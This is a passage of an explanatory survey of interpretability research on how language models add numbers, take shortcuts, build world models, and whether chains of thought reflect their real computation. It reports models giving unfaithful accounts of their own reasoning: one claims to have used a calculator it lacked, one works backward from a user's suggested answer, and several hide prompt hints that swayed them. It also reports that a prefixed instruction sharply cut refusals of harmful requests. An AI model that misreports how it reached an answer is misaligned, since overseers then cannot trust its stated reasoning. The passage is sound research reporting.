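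Models may lack a general method for carrying even when they have some information about carries. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) found that when language models add several numbers, their activations cluster by the digit the model is about to write and, within each cluster, separate by the amount carried from the column to the right. Errors concentrate between clusters. But according to *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026), studies of large pretrained models have found no systematic carrying procedure, perhaps because the models' training data never required one. In the same paper, a small transformer trained only on multiplication did learn to represent each carry explicitly when a space preceded each digit of the answer.

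The results for Llama 3 may not carry over to models that split numbers into tokens differently. Llama 3 reads any number up to 999 as one token, so it can produce the answer to 36 + 59 in a single step. Gemma 2 9B uses a separate token for each digit, so it must have some further way of combining the digits.

### How Claude explained its answer

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word, and it replied "95". When they asked how it got this, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. But the graph for its one-word answer contained the same features as before, some estimating the sum while others worked out its last digit.

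The explanation is correct arithmetic and gives the right answer, so checking it would not reveal that the model used a different method. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while its method for adding developed separately as training adjusted its weights. Nothing in that process requires the explanation to match the method. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) investigates whether further training can teach models to describe their internal computations accurately, and whether a model can learn to describe its own computations better than another model can.

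## Which right answers rest on a shortcut or an incoherent internal model?

Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by a method that schools don't teach, but the method computes the sum. A shortcut instead relies on a regularity in the training data, so it gives right answers only where that regularity holds. For example, some small models answer two-hop questions through direct links that bypass the bridge entity.

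A model can be highly accurate and still rely on a shortcut. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a simplified game of Connect 4, in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move unless the chosen column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, its moves are legal in more than 99% of positions, even though it keeps no record of the board.

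A board with a full column would expose the program, just as the Keats–Shelley House exposed the toy model's reliance on Latin-looking names. But a model can also fail on an unusual input because that input is harder, so researchers also change the suspected cause, in the prompt or in the activations, and check whether the answer changes with it.

### Sums that skip the steps

Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, used chains of small sums. A model can work through a chain one step at a time, or it can add up all the numbers, each with the sign directly in front of it. The two methods often give the same answer, but they give different answers when a variable follows a minus sign, as in the second problem below, which is made up.

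| Problem | Step by step | Adding up the numbers |
|---|---|---|
| a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b | 9 | 9 |
| a = 6 + 2, b = 10 − a, c = 4 + b | 6 | 22 |

The researchers trained 12-layer GPT-2 models from scratch on problems with up to five steps. When the steps always came in order, the model solved all the new problems of that length, 99% of those with six steps and nearly 90% of those with seven.

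Patching confirmed that this model worked step by step. The effect of changing the first number appeared at the end of each step in turn, in deeper and deeper layers. When the researchers changed the early numbers but kept an intermediate result the same, the effect faded after that step, so the later steps depended on the intermediate result rather than the early numbers. The model failed completely when each token could attend only to the six most recent tokens, the length of one step.

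A second model, trained on steps in shuffled order, did much worse. The table shows its accuracy on problems whose steps were in order, grouped by how many variables followed a minus sign. Guessing would give about 4%.

| Steps | None | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 83% | 35% | – | – |
| 4 | 100% | 33% | 8% | 12% | – |
| 5 | 92% | 20% | 4% | 5% | 3% |

Reordering the steps generally changed accuracy much less than adding one variable after a minus sign. This fits a model that adds up the numbers, since 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 equals 4 − 3 + 6 + 2. Variables after a minus sign made little difference to the first model's accuracy, even on seven-step problems.

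The second model's shortcut persisted despite many counterexamples in its training data. A quarter of the steps in that data subtracted a variable, so the shortcut failed on roughly two thirds of the five-step problems. Presumably it persisted because keeping track of shuffled variables is much harder to learn.

GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, all from 2024, had similar trouble when they had to answer immediately. On three-step problems, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100% with no subtracted variables to about 30% with two. Its accuracy was higher than that even on nine-step problems with no subtracted variables. Negative numbers can't explain the drop, because Lin and colleagues kept every intermediate result between 0 and 22. But they checked only these larger models' answers, and a model that works in steps might also make more errors on 10 − a than on a − 3.

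### Sentence patterns that stand in for a topic

Asked "Where is Paris located?", a competent model answers "France". Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, report that a model also answered "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a meaningless question with the same grammatical pattern. They suspected that models learn to associate sentence patterns with topics and use the pattern in place of the meaning.

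To test this, they fine-tuned OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 statements of facts drawn from Wikipedia. Each kind of fact, such as a place's country or a work's genre, always came in its own grammatical pattern. The wording was neutral, for instance "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with", so the words gave no hint of the topic. The researchers then tested facts in the usual pattern and in a pattern from another topic. These are the results for the 13-billion-parameter Instruct model:

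| Wording | Usual pattern | Another topic's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Random words | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase with different grammar | 84% | 50% |

The first row gives the clearest evidence, because accuracy more than halves when the pattern changes, even though the facts are of the same kind in both columns. A model that had only memorised which names go together would do about equally well in both. Replacing words with their antonyms made almost no difference as long as the usual pattern stayed in place. But the Paris example overstates the effect, because the pattern alone is rarely enough. With random words, the three models were right only 13–24% of the time.

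The researchers had built the link between pattern and topic into the training data, so this experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces one. They therefore tested existing models on tasks such as classifying sentiment. When they replaced words with synonyms, OLMo 2 7B scored 85% on patterns the researchers had classed as familiar and 48% on the others. GPT-4o scored 69% and 36%, while Llama 4 Maverick scored 33% on both.

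However, they classed a pattern as familiar if the model answered correctly with its original wording. If some instructions are just harder to follow, the model will also tend to do worse on versions of them with synonyms, whether or not it links patterns to topics. They could confirm the training data only for OLMo 2.

Sentence patterns may affect safety training too. OLMo 2 7B Instruct refused 40% of 1,000 harmful requests, but only 2.5% when the researchers put an instruction from a set of harmless reasoning exercises before each one. The sentence pattern can't fully explain this drop, because a version of the instruction with synonyms kept the pattern but lowered the rate only to 35.7%. Instructions from a set of maths exercises often raised the refusal rate. The researchers did not test remedies, but Zewe reports in MIT News that they may try training data with more varied sentence patterns.

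### An impossible street map

Some models seem to have learned an internal record of a whole domain's structure, such as the layout of a city. Researchers call this record a world model. Vafa and colleagues tested for one by training transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections. They trained one model only on shortest routes, another on shortest routes from slightly distorted versions of the map, and a third on random walks.

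By the usual measures, all three did very well. Nearly all their predicted turns were legal, and the first model found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of origin and destination. The researchers then introduced two stricter measures, both based on what can follow a route:

- Compression uses two routes that end at the same intersection and have the same destination. Whatever can legally follow one can also follow the other, so the model should accept the same continuations after both.
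- Distinction uses two routes that end in different situations. Some continuations are legal after only one of them, and recall is the share of these that the model also accepts after only that one.

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, distorted map | 100% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

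Detours exposed the same weakness. When the researchers replaced 1% of turns with the legal turn that the model considered least likely, the shortest-route model's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66%, and when they replaced 10%, it fell to 6%. The random-walk model still produced valid routes about half the time with three quarters of its turns replaced.

They also drew the map implied by the random-walk model's routes. It had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and flyovers crossing other streets. For comparison, they drew a map from correct routes with random errors added at the model's own error rate. That map was much closer to the real one, which suggested that random errors alone did not explain the flaws in the model's map.

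Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk model's activations and reached a different diagnosis. They computed a direction for each intersection by averaging the model's activations there and subtracting the overall average. These directions identified the taxi's current location with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections.

To test whether the model uses them, they placed the taxi at an intersection X, one move from its destination, and edited its location to another intersection T, from which a different move was correct:

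h′ = h + 1.5u(T) − 1.5u(X)

The model then made the right move for T in 93% of tests, compared with 8% when the researchers used random intersections and 0% without an edit. Linear probes could also predict which intersection a legal move would lead to, with 89% accuracy. The model therefore contains a good map and uses it to choose turns.

The taxi model's illegal turns come largely from superposition. The model represents more than 4,500 intersections as directions in a small part of its activations, so the directions overlap. When the signal for the current intersection is weak, noise can make another intersection's direction the strongest, and the model may output a turn that is legal there but not where the taxi is. The signal weakens most late in a ride when the destination is still far away. Such positions made up 0.1% of those on ordinary rides but 5.4% of those in the test that produced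 the strange map.

Strengthening the correct direction after every move raised the share of rides without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%. It also raised the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69, but that is still well below 1, so it fixed only part of the problem.

Many of the mix-ups don't show in the output. Intersections with the same legal turns have similar directions, so when the model confuses two of them, its next turn is usually still legal, even though it is based on the wrong location.

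This defence applies only to the random-walk model. For the two models trained on shortest routes, the same method reliably identified only 13% and 17% of intersections, so these models had the worst maps even though they were the best at finding short routes.

The original network's shape and the length of the test routes may also have contributed to the failures. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) found that making the network deeper substantially improved results on the taxi task, but making it wider barely helped. The paper also limited the test to routes that require no more planning than those in training, because a model with a good map could still fail by planning badly.

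### Orbits without Newton's law

Kepler could predict where a planet would be by fitting an ellipse to its path. Newton's law of gravity, F = Gm₁m₂/r², explains the ellipses and can be used to calculate other things, such as how strongly the sun pulls on the planet. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer that predicts orbits learns anything like Newton's law.

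Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences. It predicted planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. They then fine-tuned it to predict the size of the gravitational force and searched for the formula that best matched its predictions. The same search recovered Newton's law from the predictions of a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities. For the transformer, it found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance.

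The result shows that training on orbits did not prepare the model to learn forces correctly. It is weaker evidence about how the model predicts orbits, because a model that fitted ellipses, as Kepler did, could be coherent and still fail this test.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced much of the failure to the format of the data. The original study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token. An untrained model doesn't know that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. Even after training, the best linear estimate of the bins' positions from the model's representations had an R² of only about 0.86, and the points of a circular orbit came out as four blurred clusters. A model needs accurate distances to compute a force that depends on them.

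Liu and colleagues then gave transformers continuous coordinates, with some noise added during training so that small errors would not build up. The models learned to fit ellipses. Getting them to represent forces took one more change, which was to let them attend only to the most recent positions. For a small time step Δt, Newton's law gives approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − (Δt)² GM r(t)/‖r(t)‖³

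where r is the planet's position relative to the sun and M is the sun's mass. Two positions are therefore enough to predict the next one if the model computes the force, whereas fitting an ellipse is easier with a long stretch of orbit. The original failure seems to reflect the choice of inputs and context length more than a general limit of transformers.

### Does an Othello network represent the board?

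The best-known evidence for coherent world models comes from Othello, a game in which players capture lines of each other's discs on an 8 × 8 board. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) reports that a transformer trained only on lists of moves developed a representation of the board that influenced its predictions. Linear probes read the board well when trained to label discs as the current player's or the opponent's instead of black or white. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) attributes this to the rules for legal moves, which depend on whose disc is whose, not on its colour.

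Editing a representation tests whether it affects the model's output. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers shifted the representation of an empty square in the direction for "current player's disc". The model then predicted different moves, although the moves in its input had not changed. Such experiments support a two-step account in which the network first updates its representation of the board and then computes the legal moves.

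Vafa and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by jylin04 and colleagues that describes the same kind of network as a bag of heuristics, like those Nikankin and colleagues found for arithmetic. Vafa and colleagues' own tests are consistent with this. When they fine-tuned models to output the whole board, the predicted board was often wrong but still had the same legal moves as the real one, so the models had recovered "enough of" the board to play legally.

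In another test, they assigned each board position a label of 0 or 1 at random, fine-tuned models on a small set of examples, and compared the predictions on new games:

respecting the board = P(same prediction, given the same board)

distinguishing boards = P(different prediction, given different boards)

A model that organises games by their board should treat two games that reach the same position alike, and so score high on both measures. After fine-tuning on the same examples, the transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 and 0.62, while an untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to play legally had therefore not made the model more inclined to rely on the board when learning new tasks.

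Training data also makes a large difference. In the 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues found that an Othello model trained on championship games did poorly on both compression and distinction, and failed immediately when they forced it to make unusual moves. A model trained on random legal games did well on both measures and kept playing almost perfectly. As with the taxis, random data probably helped because it covers situations that good players and efficient drivers rarely get into.

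As with addition, a set of local rules and a board representation can be the same thing described at different levels. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) looks for neurons that follow explicit rules and also accepts the two-step account. The two descriptions conflict only if the rules have gaps that make the network fail on particular sequences of moves.

Evidence from general language models is more limited. The 2024 study tested several of them on seating puzzles with three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fully determined the seating. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often accepted a further clue after one set and rejected it after the other. Its compression score, which measures this consistency, was 0.21. GPT-4 can evidently solve such puzzles without consistently tracking which arrangements remain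 possible.

### Wrong in the middle layers, right at the end

A model can also favour the wrong answer partway through the network and still output the right one. *Wrong Before Right* (Deng, 2026) studied this in 17 Qwen, Llama and Mistral models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The main test used 278 pairs of prompts that differ only in a detail that reverses the answer, such as a "not".

At each layer ℓ, Deng read off the scores of the two candidate answers, + and −, for both prompts, a and b:

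D(ℓ) = [score₊(a) − score₋(a)] − [score₊(b) − score₋(b)]

Comparing the two prompts cancels any general preference for one of the words. If + finally scores 3 points higher than − on prompt a and 2 points lower on prompt b, D is 5. If + scores 0.5 points higher on a and 1.5 points higher on b at a middle layer, D is −1 there, which has the wrong sign. Deng calls such a reversal a wrong-dip.

Because the logit lens can mislead in middle layers, Deng also transplanted activations into a neutral prompt, as in Patchscopes, to see whether they produced the wrong answer. This often confirmed the dip, but for Llama 3 8B the dip shrank from 0.72 to 0.023. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, increased the dip measured by transplanting by 0.14 to 0.18 in Qwen2.5 models with at least 3 billion parameters, but slightly reduced it in Llama 3 8B. All the models answered at least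 97% of the pairs correctly, so these differences were not visible in their outputs.

If late layers correct the error, weakening them should mainly affect the prompts with large dips. Deng removed everything the last 15% of layers add to the residual stream. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy fell only from 98% to 95%. But 11% of answers changed in the third of pairs with the largest dips, and none in the third with the smallest. On a second set of prompts, about who did what to whom, the figures were 29% and 3%.

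This matters to anyone who compresses a model to make it cheaper to run. When Deng simplified the weight matrices in the late layers, prompts with large dips were several times more likely to fail. The dips did not predict which answers would fail after quantization, which stores all the weights less precisely and so introduces errors throughout the network.

Training can make the problem worse without lowering accuracy. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5 1.5B on right answers alone brought it to 100% on the test but nearly tripled the dip. Adding a penalty for favouring the wrong answer in middle layers gave the same accuracy and cut the dip by two thirds. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the penalty also made right answers more likely to survive compression of the middle layers.

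A dip in an unaltered model isn't necessarily a fault, since a network might reasonably process the rest of a sentence before applying its "not". Dips become a problem when someone changes the late layers and checks only average accuracy. Deng's evidence is strongest for choices between two fixed answers, and the tests with freely written responses did not settle whether dips predict failures there.

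Other studies suggest that answers often form late, though the model doesn't always favor a wrong answer first. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) studied plus and minus signs in mathematics and found that the sign a Qwen model correctly wrote scored below the alternative until 94% of the way through the network. *The Shape of Wisdom* (2026) found only a weak trace of the answer to short factual questions in the first half to two thirds of four models. The answer then appeared at a single layer, and wrong answers appeared in the same way. A poor reading from an early layer can therefore mean that the model has no answer yet, so Deng's transplants are better evidence than the readings alone.

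### A direction between recall and reasoning

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction in a model's activations that separates working something out from recalling it. They collected questions that call for reasoning, such as "(5 + 2) × 3", and questions that call for recall, such as the capital of the USA. At each layer, they took the activations at the last token of the question, just before the model begins to answer, and subtracted the average for recall questions from the average for reasoning questions. The resulting direction separated the two kinds of question in Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B, across several subjects and in both English and Chinese. In one collection, the activations' position along the direction correlated with GPT-4o's ratings of how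 much reasoning each question needed, at 0.84 in Llama 3 8B and 0.75 in Mistral 7B. Programming tasks, which need both reasoning and recall, fell near the boundary between the two kinds.

The researchers then steered the models along this direction, towards reasoning on reasoning questions and towards recall on recall questions, after tuning the steering strength on separate examples. Steering improved performance on both kinds of question. The researchers interpret the direction as a control that shifts a model between applying general rules and relying on memory.

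The steering result shows that the direction affects performance, but the evidence for two modes is less direct. Hong and colleagues labelled the questions by what they seem to require, not by how the model answered them. Lin and colleagues' problems would count as reasoning questions even if the model just added up the numbers. A reading along this direction therefore can't rule out a shortcut. A stronger test would compare the same model on problems where the shortcut works and problems where it fails, and check whether steering helps with the second kind.

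### Fractured representations or parallel mechanisms?

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares small networks that each draw a single picture. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where people evolved images by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. The researchers used gradient descent, the method used to train language models, to train others to draw the same pictures.

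Kumar and colleagues changed individual weights in evolved and trained networks that drew nearly identical pictures. In an evolved network that drew a skull, changing a single weight could open and close the mouth. Similar changes in the trained network distorted the picture in ways that made little sense. The researchers call the trained networks' representations fractured, because they split up what should be one concept, and entangled, because they mix concepts that should be separate. They suspect that large models have the same flaw, and that it harms their ability to generalise and to keep learning. The experiments on tiny drawing networks don't establish this for language models.

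Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, are more optimistic. They distinguish three kinds of understanding:

- Conceptual understanding connects different descriptions of one thing, as when a single feature responds to many ways of referring to the Golden Gate Bridge.
- State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts and keeps track of changes, as a board representation does in Othello.
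- Principled understanding replaces many memorised cases with a compact general method, as can happen during grokking.

Beckmann and Queloz argue that a model can have all three while still using memorised phrases and crude heuristics. These mechanisms run in parallel, sometimes on the same task, which is one way models differ from people. They therefore ask which mechanisms handle a particular task, instead of whether language models in general understand. They accept that the mixture affects how far people can trust a model, since evidence of a good mechanism doesn't show that the model will use it every time.

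The taxi models partly support both sides. The random-walk model has an accurate map that it sometimes fails to use properly, which fits Beckmann and Queloz's account. The shortest-route models produce excellent routes from a poor map, which is closer to what Kumar and colleagues fear. But gradient descent produced all of these models, as well as Lin and colleagues' two arithmetic models, one of which worked step by step while the other took a shortcut. The training method alone therefore doesn't determine whether a network's internal model is coherent. For both the taxi and arithmetic models, the training data made much of the difference.

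## Does written reasoning show the computation that produced the answer?

Reading a model's chain of thought is much easier than tracing its activations, and many people treat the text as a record of how the model reached its answer. According to *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025), about a quarter of the papers in a survey of the field explicitly use chains of thought as an interpretability technique. Whether this use is justified depends on what role the written steps play in producing the answer.

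A written step can cause what follows, because the model takes its own earlier words as input. It can also justify what follows, by giving a reader good reason to believe it. *Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with human arithmetic. Someone who adds 204 and 597 on paper uses each line to get the next. Someone who has to show their work for 4 + 7 probably remembers the answer and then writes down steps that justify 11 but did not produce it. Text can also help cause an answer without justifying it, like the filler numbers that raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy in Greenblatt's tests.

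Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the 1 only after it had answered "95", so that description could not have caused the answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer and can affect it, but the model may produce the answer without using it.

### How to test a chain of thought

One test is to alter the written steps and see whether the answer changes. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues did this with a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, using alterations such as cutting the reasoning short or inserting mistakes. If the answer stays the same however the steps are altered, the model probably didn't need them.

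*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) applies the idea to single steps. In simplified form, the effect of a step s is

effect(s) = P(Y = 1 | s intact) − P(Y = 1 | s altered)

Y is 1 if the model gives the same answer when made to answer early as it does after the full chain. The alterations are small changes to the numbers in the text. If the early answer matches 90% of the time with the step intact and 88% of the time with a wrong number in it, the effect is only 0.02, and the step counts as "decorative". A step with a large effect counts as "true thinking".

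When a chain repeats information, altering one step may have little effect on the answer even if the model uses what that step says. For example, if two lines both state that there are 12 apples, altering either one may change nothing, even though the model needs the number. Backup components cause the same problem in patching experiments. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* reduces the risk of underestimating a step's effect by altering the surrounding steps as well.

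In another test, researchers add a hint to the prompt, such as a note that a teacher favours option B, and select the cases in which the model switches to B. If the chain of thought argues for B without mentioning the note, it has left out something that affected the answer. This test can detect an omission, but researchers have to trace features inside the model to find out what computation took place.

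### Three calculations by Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to compare three chains of thought, all of which looked like ordinary working.

In one case, Claude had to find the square root of 0.64. The graph showed it computing the square root of 64, which is 8, and this led to the 0.8 it wrote down, so the text matched the computation.

In another example, the model had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it can't work out directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had no access to one, and gave a number. The graph contained no sign of a calculation, so the number seems to have been a guess. Lindsey and colleagues can't rule out a computation their method missed. For instance, the model might favour certain digits because the cosine of a random angle is most likely to be close to 1 or −1.

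In the last prompt, the user asked for the same cosine as one step of a longer problem and added that they had worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The final step was to multiply the cosine by 5. According to the graph, Claude took the 4 from the user's message, divided it by 5, and wrote the result, 0.8, as the cosine. Multiplying by 5 then gave 4, so a reader would think Claude had used the cosine to find the answer, when it had worked backward from the user's answer to get the cosine.

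An answer of 0.8 doesn't by itself show that Claude used the user's suggestion, because the cosine of 23,423 radians is about 0.76. Lindsey and colleagues therefore changed the suggestion. On the cosine problem, the chain of thought consistently ended at whatever answer the user had proposed. On the square-root problem, Claude always found that the square root of 64 is 8 and gave the right answer, despite some second-guessing. The researchers also suppressed the features for "4", "5" and "divide by 5", and each time the model's response moved away from 0.8.

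These are strong individual cases, but they don't show how often Claude works backwards. Lindsey and colleagues call the examples somewhat artificial and say they already had a clear guess about what they would find. They also can't explain why the model used the user's answer, because their graphs hold the attention weights fixed.

*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) compares the features that are active when a model answers directly with those active when it reasons in writing. Removing the features common to both had a similarly large effect in the two modes, while features active only during written reasoning contributed almost nothing more. So writing out the reasoning didn't seem to bring in other features that mattered to the answer. This doesn't settle whether the written reasoning was faithful, because a model could use the same features to carry out the steps it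 writes down.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) judges explanations by whether they predict how a model will react to a changed prompt. On Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on, interpretability tools gave no improvement over reading the transcript. The study also found many unfaithful chains of thought without planting any cues. In some, the model gave a wrong reason, and in others it gave no false reason but left out so much about its decision that a reader could not have predicted what it did.

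### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

According to *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024), Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a model can take its answer from a superficial cue in the prompt and then write a chain of thought that rationalises the answer without mentioning the cue.

Their work predates reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of these, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a DeepSeek model. They added hints that pointed to wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. The hints swayed the models, but the chains of thought often did not mention them.

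Chen and colleagues also tested whether more training would solve the problem. They trained an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with outcome-based reinforcement learning, which rewards a model only for its results. Anthropic reports that faithfulness rose substantially at first, then levelled off at 28% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and at 20% on GPQA, a set of harder science questions. Rewarding right answers encourages good reasoning, but it doesn't directly reward a model for disclosing where an answer came from.

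*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) concludes from several studies that reasoning models are more faithful than models without reasoning training, though still far from fully faithful. One of the comparisons covered QwQ-32B, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1. *Lie to Me* (2026) points out that this comparison used only MMLU questions and one kind of hint, in which the user suggests an answer.

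Models released in 2026 still follow planted hints, though they are less likely to do so when the hint is wrong. It is hard to compare how often they and older models mention the hints in their reasoning, because many developers now release only a summary of it. The summary might leave out a hint that the full reasoning mentions.

Hint tests also depend on judging whether the model used the hint. A model may mention a hint and then solve the problem independently. If the hint points to the right answer, the model might have reached that answer on a second attempt even without the hint. Wrong hints give clearer evidence. If a model switches to the wrong answer that a hint suggests, the hint probably caused the switch.

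### Opposite questions with the same answer

Prompts rarely contain planted hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions by asking each one in both directions, such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?"

Researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model reasoned that a place in the Northern Hemisphere can't be south of one in the Southern Hemisphere, and answered "no". By the same argument, the salt flat is south of the river. But when asked whether it is, the model wrote that "south of" isn't meaningful for places on different continents, and again answered "no". Over 200 attempts at each question, it answered "no" 99% of the time to the first and 63% to the second. Either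 chain of thought could pass for honest reasoning on its own, but together they suggest that the model was biased towards answering "no" and produced an argument to fit.

Arcuschin and colleagues built 4,834 such pairs, on subjects such as the release dates of films and the lengths of books, and collected ten responses to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

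- The model's accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Across all questions of that type, the model leaned towards "yes" or "no" by at least 5%.
- The version with lower accuracy was the one whose right answer went against that lean.

The table shows results for some of the models they tested.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
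| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking | 0.04% |

Newer models weren't always more faithful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking was about as accurate as Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 on these questions but had four times as many unfaithful pairs.

The lowest rates are hard to interpret. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had only two unfaithful pairs with a limit of 1,024 thinking tokens, partly because it often declined to answer for lack of information. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, it declined much less often and had slightly more unfaithful pairs, some of them because it invented reasons for a "yes" or "no". Arcuschin and colleagues' stricter filtering of ambiguous questions lowered the range across models from 3.2–19.6% to 0.04–13.5%, but they estimate that about 2% of the pairs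 may still be ambiguous. That is more than the share they flagged as unfaithful for the best models.

Inconsistent answers could also arise if different wording leads a model to recall different facts, and it then reasons faithfully from them. Among models with enough unfaithful pairs to analyse, a median of 18% of those pairs cited the same facts but changed the argument, which different recall can't explain. In a median of 52%, only the facts changed. Arcuschin and colleagues think the pattern of changes is too selective to come from independent recall, and probes detected part of the bias in the activations before the reasoning began. They still don't consider the direction of cause and effect settled. Their test measures whether a model's behaviour is consistent, which is necessary but not sufficient for faithful reasoning.

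They found a different problem in proofs. Using 215 problems from the Putnam, a difficult university mathematics competition, they looked for right answers that depended on a clearly illogical step. One problem asks for which positive integers n the equation

2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ

has a solution in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without thinking, tried one set of numbers for n = 2, found that it failed, and announced that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every n above 1. The answer, n = 1, is right, but the examination appears nowhere in the text. In a separate conversation, the same model classified the step as invalid. The answer must have had some other source, perhaps recall or a good guess.

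Such shortcuts were less common in reasoning models for all three developers tested. They also tended to recur on the same problems. When the researchers generated new solutions to problems with a confirmed shortcut, 65% of the new solutions contained a shortcut, compared with a baseline of 18.8%.

Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought is better for spotting unreliable answers than for certifying good ones. They cite two training methods that might make the written reasoning more faithful. Verbalization fine-tuning, from Turpin and colleagues in 2025, cut undetected unfaithfulness from 88% to 6%. A 2026 method by Hase and Potts trains on reversed questions much like those Arcuschin and colleagues used.

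### Right answers beside broken reasoning

If a chain of thought produces the answer, spoiling the chain should usually spoil the answer. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic*, searched for small changes to a question that ruin the reasoning and leave the answer right. Their method, MATCHA, inserts random tokens into the question, then replaces the most influential ones to maximise

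L = L(reasoning) − λ L(answer)

Each term measures how much the model's predictions for that part of the text change, and λ adjusts for the parts' different lengths. A language model checks that the question still has the same meaning. A second version keeps the words the same and slightly shifts the vectors that represent them.

In one example, the question asks how many balloons Joan, Sally and Jessica have in total if they have 9, 5 and 2. With a few junk tokens added to the question, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model still gave the correct answer, 16, but its written reasoning counted Jessica's balloons twice and reached 18. The model then wrote that the two totals didn't match.

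Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the inserted tokens produced a right answer with wrong reasoning on 3.7–13.7% of the questions the models had originally answered correctly. The shifted vectors did so on 5.8–15.2%.

However, Jiang and colleagues had the models answer first and reason afterwards. They chose this order to keep the answer fixed while they disturbed the reasoning, but it also meant the reasoning could not have caused the answer. MATCHA therefore shows that after-the-fact explanations are fragile, but doesn't measure how much models depend on reasoning they write before answering. Random tokens alone also produced much of the effect. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, they succeeded with Llama 3 8B 10.0% of the time, compared with 14.7% for the full method. More often, the inserted tokens made the answer wrong, in 30–50% of cases on average, depending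 on the model.

In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) started a model's reasoning with an arithmetic error, such as 3 + 4 = 6, and let the model continue. In one case, the error carried through the whole chain of thought, which concluded that the answer was $20, but the model then gave the user the correct answer, $18.

Three DeepSeek-R1 models, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, most often corrected the error silently, giving the right answer while leaving the error uncorrected in their reasoning. They did this in 55–78% of cases on GSM8K problems and 41–59% on a harder set of maths problems. They corrected the error openly in under 6% of the GSM8K cases. Qwen3-4B corrected the error more often openly than silently, by 42.7% to 20.1% on GSM8K and 81.9% to 10.8% on the harder set.

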